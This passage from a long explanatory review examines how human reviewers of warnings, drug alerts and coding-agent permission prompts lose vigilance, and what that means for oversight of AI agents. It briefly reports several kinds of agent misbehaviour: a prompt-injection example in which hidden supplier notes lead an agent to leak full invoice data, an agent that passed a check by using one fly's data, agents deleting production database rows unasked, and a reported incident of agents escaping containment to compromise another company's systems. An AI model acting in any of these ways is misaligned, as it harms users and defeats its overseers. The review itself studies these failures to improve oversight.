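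Brain activity fell with repetition, and so did the number of fixations, or times people's eyes settled on part of a warning. Fixations averaged 9.1 per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. Within a day, the average fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. It rose by about 0.37 overnight, roughly half the loss. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day. Fixations on the warnings whose appearance changed fell about a third more slowly within a day but recovered no better overnight.

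Someone who recognizes a warning may need only a glance to respond correctly, so people who look at warnings less don't necessarily make worse decisions. The participants also had nothing to approve, and each image stayed on the screen for three seconds whatever they did.

### Three weeks of app warnings

The same team measured students' decisions in a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store they believed was unconnected with the researchers. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, including "Delete your photos" and "Sell your web-browsing data". They saw just under five of these screens a day, and more than a third included a forbidden permission.

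| | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning kept changing its appearance | 87% | 76% |

Refusals declined slowly. In the statistical model, when the warnings' appearance stayed the same, each one lowered the odds of a refusal by less than 3%. Over the 71 or so warnings that a student saw, that is enough to lower a refusal rate from 87% to about 50%. After a break of a day or more, the odds of a refusal were about 2.2 times as high, but this estimate is imprecise and would narrowly fail the usual two-sided significance test.

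Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline (21 of 32 percentage points). The new appearance gave students no new information about the permissions, so a change in their standard is a poor explanation for that part of the decline. A questionnaire at the end also suggests that their standard had not changed much. Students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones, even though those with the unchanging warning were by then accepting nearly half of the risky apps. But they may have been repeating what the quiz had taught them, and their concern could have been higher at the start, when nobody asked about it.

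Installing a risky app did the students no harm, and Vance and colleagues concede that some may have learned to ignore warnings that repeatedly proved false. This could explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings changed. It explains the gap between the groups less well, because both had the same harmless experience. It could still account for the gap if a new-looking warning made people doubt that their experience applied. The analysis also covers only the risky apps. Without data on how often students refused safe apps, nobody can calculate sensitivity and criterion separately.

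Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. A coding agent's prompts usually share one format, so a user who has stopped looking at requests to run tests may not look at a request to delete something either.

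### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software may show an alert that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023 and found that prescribers had overridden 98.9% of them.

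Doctors also answer alerts very quickly. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) followed 1,152 physicians in Singapore from the day their hospital introduced an alert about urinary catheters that had been in place for a long time. The physicians dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and dismissed 72.5% of them within three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. The alert's wording never changed, though, so a doctor who had read it once had little reason to read it again, whereas a permission prompt shows a new command each time.

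To test whether dismissing alerts had become a habit, the study gave each physician a habit strength, H, which started at 0 and changed after every alert:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + α(aₜ − Hₜ)

Here, aₜ is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. If α is 0.05, fourteen dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.51. An increase of one standard deviation in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. But H is only a weighted record of earlier dismissals. The alert came back each time a physician opened the patient's file, so H would also rise if the physician kept dismissing it because the patient still needed the catheter.

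Researchers often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", which can mean at least two things. Doctors may have too much information to sort through, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 drug alerts.

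Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Workload, whether measured by patients or by visits, made no difference to acceptance.

Clinicians may have overridden repeated reminders because they were sticking to an earlier decision, not because the repeats had worn them down. A clinician who considered a reminder and rejected it for good reasons has no cause to accept it for the same patient a month later. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it, which fits this explanation.

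Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance fell as the novelty wore off. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, possibly because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The results are evidence against a slow decline over months, but the study could easily have missed a fast one, because monthly acceptance rates would hide a drop over the first few days. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped looking closely at reminders in general before the new ones arrived. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance of those had almost no room to fall. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

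An experiment can separate the effect of the number of alerts from the effects of differences between doctors and patients. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), 127 students entered 60 prescriptions, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them. All the students then entered the same 20 prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts.

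| Alerts in the first phase | Median time spent on each later alert | Correct responses to later alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of prescriptions | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% of prescriptions | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% of prescriptions | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on each one but were no less accurate. The number of earlier alerts that had been relevant made no difference, perhaps because nobody told the students whether their responses were right. In every group, students did better when the right response was to override the alert than when it was to cancel the order. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students learned to favor overriding because it let them finish the task.

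Some overrides have more to do with when the alert appears. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

### When is overriding right?

Clinicians may be right to override most alerts, because most are false or irrelevant. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) report that pharmacists at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany, checked 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. The pharmacists judged 82.7% correct in content, but only 19.6% of those were relevant to the patient. For example, the software warned that taking candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium levels, which is true but was irrelevant to a patient whose potassium was normal. Only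 about 16% of the 647 alerts were both correct and relevant, even though the hospital had customized the system before introducing it.

Other researchers have judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by having pharmacists or physicians check patients' records against written criteria. Poly and colleagues found that the share judged appropriate varied widely within every common type of alert.

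| What the alert concerned | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Assessors within a study usually agreed with one another, so careless judging probably doesn't account for these ranges. The studies used different criteria and alert systems, and some chose unusual samples. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate, but all of them came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of these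 alerts, and only 29.4% of the 289 overrides that the researchers checked were appropriate. That override rate was far too high for these alerts, though it would have been too low for the ones in Erlangen.

The override rate can still prove that some overrides were wrong if researchers know how many alerts deserved attention. Let r be the share of alerts that doctors should heed and O the share they override. They heed only 1 − O, so the share of all alerts that they wrongly override is at least

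r − (1 − O)

If 16% of alerts are relevant, as in Erlangen, doctors could override 84% of all alerts without missing a relevant one. If they override 95%, they heed only 5 of every 100 alerts, so they must miss at least 11 of the 16 relevant ones.

In Alabama, prescribers heeded only 1.1% of allergy alerts, so they wrongly overrode some if more than about one in 90 deserved attention. Many of their overrides were probably sound. About 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before, and for 52% of all alerts the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. But prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the remaining alerts, where the hospital had no record that the patient had tolerated the drug, and 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Some of these patients may have taken the drug safely elsewhere, and most alerts were about a related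 drug rather than the one on the allergy list. Still, if prescribers had weighed each alert, they would probably have heeded noticeably more of the ones with better grounds.

The reasons prescribers gave for overrides don't show whether they had read the alerts. The most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. An override can also be appropriate by luck, when a doctor dismisses an alert without reading it and it happens to be irrelevant. Masud and colleagues cite evidence that inappropriate overrides carry about six times the risk of harm from a drug.

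A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* covers 154 hospital patients whose doctors had overridden alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. As the title indicates, the doctors seldom changed the treatment, but the alerts did lead to monitoring, a benefit that a count of canceled orders would miss.

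## Approving a coding agent's commands

A programmer who answers a coding agent's permission prompt can also approve later commands in advance by telling the agent to stop asking about them, whereas a doctor who overrides a drug alert decides only one order for one patient. The programmer's standard can therefore loosen both in the answers to single prompts and in the settings that control which prompts appear.

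### What a standing permission covers

In Claude Code's manual mode, commands that only read files, such as `ls` and `grep`, usually run without a prompt. Claude Code asks before running most other commands and before changing files. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to `npm test`, Claude Code saves the rule `npm test *` in a settings file. It then stops asking about commands that begin with `npm test` in that project, including in later sessions. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write their own rules to allow a kind of command, forbid it or always require a prompt.

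These rules match the text of a command, and the same text can have different effects. For instance, `npm test` runs a script in the project, which the agent may have edited since the user saved the rule. Broad rules also allow much more than they seem to. Devbox, for example, runs other commands in a prepared environment, so the rule `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, an instruction to delete the working folder.

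No single saved command rule is drift, because someone decides on each one, but nobody has to decide on the total. The rules don't expire, and a user who adds a narrow one every week could end the year with permissions they would have refused as a package. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from 695 incidents, calls the gradual stretching of permissions beyond their first purpose "overextension of delegated authority". The user can at least read every rule in the settings file, which nobody can do with a standard that has shifted in their head.

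### Few refusals for commands, many for plans

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. An approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

The change between them is also hard to interpret. When users save rules for routine commands, those commands drop out of the count, which should leave a riskier mix and lower the approval rate, but the rate rose. The agents may have improved, users may have become less careful, or Anthropic may have changed its counting method, which neither post describes.

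Users are much more likely to reject a plan, which describes the work the agent intends to do, than a command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and interprets the difference as a sign that they scrutinize plans more closely. That may be right, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan, because even a safe plan might build the wrong thing.

A plan also helps a reviewer by setting out the whole job. A user might reject a plan to delete every old branch on a server but approve the same deletions one command at a time. Anthropic's figures can't show whether this happens, because they don't include results for the same work under both kinds of review.

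### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's August post also describes the largest experiment so far on how people answer permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

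The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse.

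Fading attention is the best explanation for this decline. The decline doesn't show that small steps lead people to accept danger, because the dangerous command came suddenly, in the middle of ordinary work. A reviewer with a moving reference point would compare it with the last harmless command and refuse it, as readily after fifty prompts as after five. A higher criterion doesn't explain the decline well either, since it should mostly affect borderline cases and Anthropic describes these commands as clearly dangerous.

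The decline in testers' performance during the session accounts for only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have missed 874. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "yes." Others may have read the command without understanding it, or understood it and not cared.

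Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity and criterion. It also doesn't report response times, which would help distinguish testers who read the command from those who didn't.

### How far to trust the result

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The comparison would be fair if the experimenters had inserted the command at a random point, but Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session". If it came halfway through, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be those with the longest sessions, and perhaps those who clicked fastest. They might have missed the command just as often at the start.

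The late figure also comes from fairly few people. If no other group's rate exceeded 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that the late group had at most about 300 testers and about 15 refusals.

The unfamiliar setting probably lowered the number of refusals. A programmer knows which folders in their own project matter and has something to lose, while a paid tester in a temporary environment may think nothing there is worth protecting. The testers also had a task to finish. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

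Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in them. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something as serious as deleting rows from a production database without the user explicitly asking for it, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The comparison is weak because flagged sessions are unusual and users choose their own mode. But the manual-approval figure suggests that people let damaging commands through in their own work too.

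Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the post that made automated review the default, and it sells the work that the agent does. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under automated review than under the previous default. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands and built the classifier that blocked them, and it has not published the commands or the individual results. An earlier version of the classifier had missed 17% of 52 risky actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions.

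These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap between the testers and the classifier, but they cast less doubt on the finding that people miss most dangerous commands. Even if programmers working on their own projects caught three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of those commands.

Cursor, a rival company, takes the same view of prompts. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them, but they give no measurements. Cursor has also made automated review the default for new users, and it has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

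### Settings that loosen

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which turns off the approval prompts.

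The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This growth could reflect loosening standards, but the share would also rise if people stayed just as careful and wrote new rules at a constant rate, because each rule stays in place until someone deletes it. The bypass mode figure is a better guide to current practice, but Anthropic gives it for only one point in time.

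Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the figures on new and experienced users that The Decoder reported, does show a trend. Fully automatic approval rose gradually, and the figure of over 40% comes from users with 750 sessions. The study covered people who had signed up since late September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such people may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start, so the curve doesn't show how much any one person changed.

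Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring, but the reasons for interrupting make this pattern less reassuring. The most common were that the agent needed missing technical context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

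There is also evidence that users had good reason to relax. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some users also check more closely again when the stakes rise. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic selected these customers, so they may not be typical.

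People who set rules in advance may also stop fewer of an agent's actions than people who answer every prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. Some people decided on each action separately. Others first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

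The rule-setters blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach, but permissive rules were not the main reason. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The two groups' procedures differed in several ways, so Yan can't say why the rule-setters approved more.

Yan's figures imply that the people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They answered only 18 prompts, all written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were faulty. Reviewers can evidently do much better than Anthropic's testers when the series is short, the prompts are clear and faults are common, but none of this is true of a long coding session.

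### People who review agents' code

There is a longer record of people reviewing code written by agents. Programmers submit changes to a shared project as pull requests, which a reviewer can approve, send back or comment on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers over about seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
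|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient with everyone. The size of the agents' pull requests hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than growing trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But comments usually report problems, so careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, but they found that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. However, each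 reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and people may get better code from an agent as they learn how to use it. To show that the reviewers' standards had changed, someone would have to give them some of their early pull requests to review again.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its commands as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A careless approval may therefore be weak evidence of how careful a person is in general. These developers may be saving their attention for the code, where they expect to find faults, even though a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

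Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavier users both hear about more incidents and give their agents more freedom. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they can't show whether anyone's habits changed.

Reviewers may not notice that their own checking has slipped. In the interview study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some participants described deliberately reducing their oversight when little was at stake. In other situations, they didn't notice at the time that they were no longer checking properly.

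### Is this normalization of deviance?

Several people in the industry have applied Vaughan's term to AI agents. Security researcher Johann Rehberger did so in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes and endorses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Companies know that models can follow such instructions, yet they let agents take consequential actions with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time".

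This is close to Vaughan's meaning, because it concerns how organizations come to treat a safe record as a reason to relax. The record may be even weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker, unlike an O-ring, can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing. Still, the passage Willison quotes is an argument without a documented case. Vaughan could point to a written limit, measurements of each departure from it, and the meetings where those departures were accepted. To make the same claim about an AI company, someone would need its internal risk reviews.

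Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, applies the term "normalization of deviance" to individual reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026), he says that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. This example shows habituation rather than normalization of deviance, because the nurse never comes to think that a real emergency is acceptable. Brandwine's account matches the decline in Anthropic's experiment, but it adds no data.

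Anthropic announced its change of default openly and gave its reasons, so this isn't a clear case of normalization either. It resembles NASA's decision about the Artemis heat shield more than the gradual acceptance of O-ring erosion. Anthropic asked whether automated review was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Its earlier post had acknowledged that for someone who approves every action carefully, the change is "arguably a regression". The prompts were meant to get people to review commands carefully, but by August the benchmark was what people actually did. That is a reasonable way to choose between two real options, but it also makes replacing human reviewers easier to justify as they get worse at reviewing.

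### What fieldwork adds

Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Their paper, *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes a task in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed.

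The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer. A reviewer who checked only results would have counted this as a success and had one more reason to trust the agent. A track record that seems to justify a looser standard can therefore contain undetected faults.

The lead researcher described another error that would be hard to notice. Python numbers list items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph still looks plausible.

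Thorough checking also takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Their cases don't test this, because the scientists they observed were looking for errors and examined the agents' work after each run instead of approving it step by step. The fieldwork better supports the claim that faults are hard to see than the claim that reviewers' standards change.

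### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when one person approves each step as an agent gradually departs further from its instructions. Anthropic's experiment included a sudden danger but no gradual series to compare it with.

The closest paper is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The file name looks ordinary and the user has already approved the recipient, so nothing in the final request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

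Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the pooled percentages.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
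| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With more information, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and also more willing to refuse. The improvement from the third kind of prompt to the fourth could be due to chance.

The participants had not approved the earlier steps themselves, so Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether a run of approvals affects the next decision. People approved the unsafe requests at least partly because the prompt left out what they needed to know. A reviewer who lacks that information can approve something they would otherwise have refused, even if their standards haven't changed.

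Anthropic's classifier has shown something closer to a moving reference point. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had earlier approved a similar action. Nobody has tested whether people make the same mistake with their own earlier approvals.

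## What the cases have in common and what they predict for long approval sequences

The shuttle reviews, the experiments and the records of permission prompts suggest at least six ways a reviewer can come to approve something they would once have refused. One is graduated commitment, the idea behind the foot-in-the-door technique.

| Mechanism | Direction of the error | Does it need small steps? | Would a fresh reviewer make the same error? | Evidence |
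|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference point | Follows the items, so more lenient as they get worse | Yes | Not if they learned the original standard | Weak for individual approvers, better for organizations |
| Graduated commitment | Towards agreeing again | Yes | No | A small effect for favors, little support from shock experiments |
| Assimilation | Towards the last item or verdict | Yes, because the items must be similar | No | Good for perception, but the pull is weak and many verdicts show the opposite |
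| Unnoticed change | Overlooks the total change | Yes | Not if they know how the series began | Strong for images, indirect for reviewers |
| Fading attention | Misses faults of every size | No | Not if they are rested | Good in laboratories, plus one large experiment on permission prompts |
| Habituation | Misses whatever looks like earlier harmless items | No | Only if they have seen many similar messages elsewhere | Strong for security warnings, mixed for hospital alerts |

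Fading attention and habituation can make a reviewer miss even a sudden danger. The other four mechanisms need a path of small steps.

The evidence for those four is also weaker for people whose job is to approve things. Gino and Bazerman's penny-jar experiments were the most direct test, but Bazerman disowned them on Many Co-Authors after a replication failed. In the bribery experiments by Köbis and colleagues, small steps made serious misconduct less likely.

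A fresh reviewer would avoid nearly all of these errors, so giving the late items to someone new could show that the original reviewer had changed, but not how. Having the original reviewer look at the same item again after a rest would be more informative. A reviewer who had stopped reading should now refuse it, while one whose standard had moved should approve it again.

The best recent evidence that people's standards follow what they see is a case in which standards rose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and can vote that both are bad. They counted only models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month.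 The rise was similar among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it.

Better models kept joining the site during those months, and people seem to have raised their standards to match. People didn't vote more harshly right after seeing a strong model, which suggests that they compare answers with long experience rather than with the last item. The voters may also have become better at spotting flaws. Because they were judging quality rather than danger, the result doesn't show that a standard for dangerous actions would fall as readily if an agent's behavior got worse. If standards move in both directions, people whose agents are improving should become stricter about small faults.

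### Predictions for people who approve an agent's actions

These mechanisms lead to several predictions, some much more likely to be right than others. High confidence means a good test would probably confirm the prediction at least four times in five, moderate about two times in three, and low only slightly more often than not.

People will catch a smaller share of dangerous actions late in a long session than at the start if most prompts look alike and are harmless. A decline is very likely, because Anthropic's testers, students who saw repeated app warnings and people doing long monitoring tasks in laboratories all got worse. Its size is much less certain, because the fall from about 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers comes from comparing different people, and performance barely changed in some laboratory tasks.

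If reviewers tire in this way, asking them about more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. When an automated guard sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard sent only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including some the guard wrongly allowed. This result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed and still needs to be tested on people.

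As agents improve, people will catch a smaller share of the dangerous actions that remain, at least if they know these actions have become rare. This prediction warrants only moderate confidence because, although search experiments have found the effect many times, no published study seems to have varied the share of dangerous actions in an agent's prompts. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies do so.

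*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the related prediction that checking an AI system's output can take more effort as the output becomes more accurate. Even so, safer agents need not leave people worse off. If the number of dangerous actions halves, more will get through than before only if the reviewer's miss rate more than doubles, which is impossible for a reviewer who already misses 86%.

Growth in the number of actions is a greater worry. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications a public agency receives, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

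A reviewer who discovers a missed danger will probably look harder at the next few actions, and then relax again. Confidence is moderate that the reviewer will look harder and low that the effect will fade. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people each worked through six programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden fault that the automatic checks missed, and some contained a fault that made the checks fail. When a hidden fault came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 out of 24. When a task with sound code came in between, they fixed only 1 out of 11.

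Those 11 tasks came from just six people, though, and across the whole experiment participants did about as well on hidden faults before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). They also judged their own checking poorly, rating their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the hidden faults they failed to fix.

Feedback that mostly reveals needless refusals should instead make reviewers more lenient, as Lyu and colleagues found when targets were rare. Confidence in this prediction is moderate.

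People will approve a dangerous action more often after small steps than after a sudden jump, if they are still reading the prompts and no step crosses an obvious boundary. Confidence in this prediction is low, and any effect is probably modest. Someone who has stopped reading will approve the action either way, so the difference between gradual and abrupt series should be largest among people who are still paying attention. Researchers could test this by placing the same short series near the beginning of some sessions and near the end of others.

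Replacing reviewers will restore the original standard only if the newcomers learn it from somewhere other than recent approvals (moderate confidence). On Chatbot Arena, people who first voted in 2024 judged the same models more harshly, from their first recorded vote, than people who started in 2023. The newer voters hadn't drifted on the site, but they had probably used better models elsewhere and arrived with a changed standard.

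Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on AI for long periods lose the skills they need to check it. Experienced reviewers could therefore become less sensitive to faults without any change in their standard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each, but the result is consistent with the idea that practice with agents doesn't replace knowledge of the work.

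### Organizations with an uneventful record

When danger is ambiguous, an organization that is under pressure to deliver and treats an uneventful record as proof of safety will tend to loosen its safeguards. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, mainly because of the shuttle reviews. Confidence that a particular organization will then have an accident is low, since researchers have mostly studied cases that ended in one.

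Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, comparing them with NASA before Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX. In their view, each generation of models released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They acknowledge that the signs they cite, such as revised safety policies and the departure of safety researchers, could also come from organizations that are learning.

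Barkett and colleagues suggest that researchers could distinguish learning from normalization by checking what preceded each change in successive versions of each company's safety policy. Changes due to learning should follow new information about safety, while changes due to normalization should follow competitors' moves. This test would be useful, but the two kinds of event often coincide, since a competitor's new model can both add to the pressure and provide evidence about the risks.

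The industry's record now also includes a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems, according to an OpenAI report that Barkett and colleagues cite. Vaughan's cycle begins with a warning that people come to explain away, so how companies changed their rules after this incident may reveal more than anything they did in quieter years.

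### A plan with five dangerous steps

Several poor reviews might still add up to a good safeguard. Suppose that a harmful plan needs five actions, that each is recognizably dangerous, and that refusing any one of them stops the plan. If each review catches a dangerous action with probability q, whatever happened in the other reviews, the chance of stopping the plan is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

The five reviews stop the plan 52% of the time if q is 13.6%, the average for Anthropic's testers, and 23% of the time if q is 5%, the rate late in a session. Other assumptions give quite different answers.

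| Assumption | Chance of stopping the plan |
|---|---|
| Each review independently catches 13.6% | 52% |
| Each review independently catches 5% | 23% |
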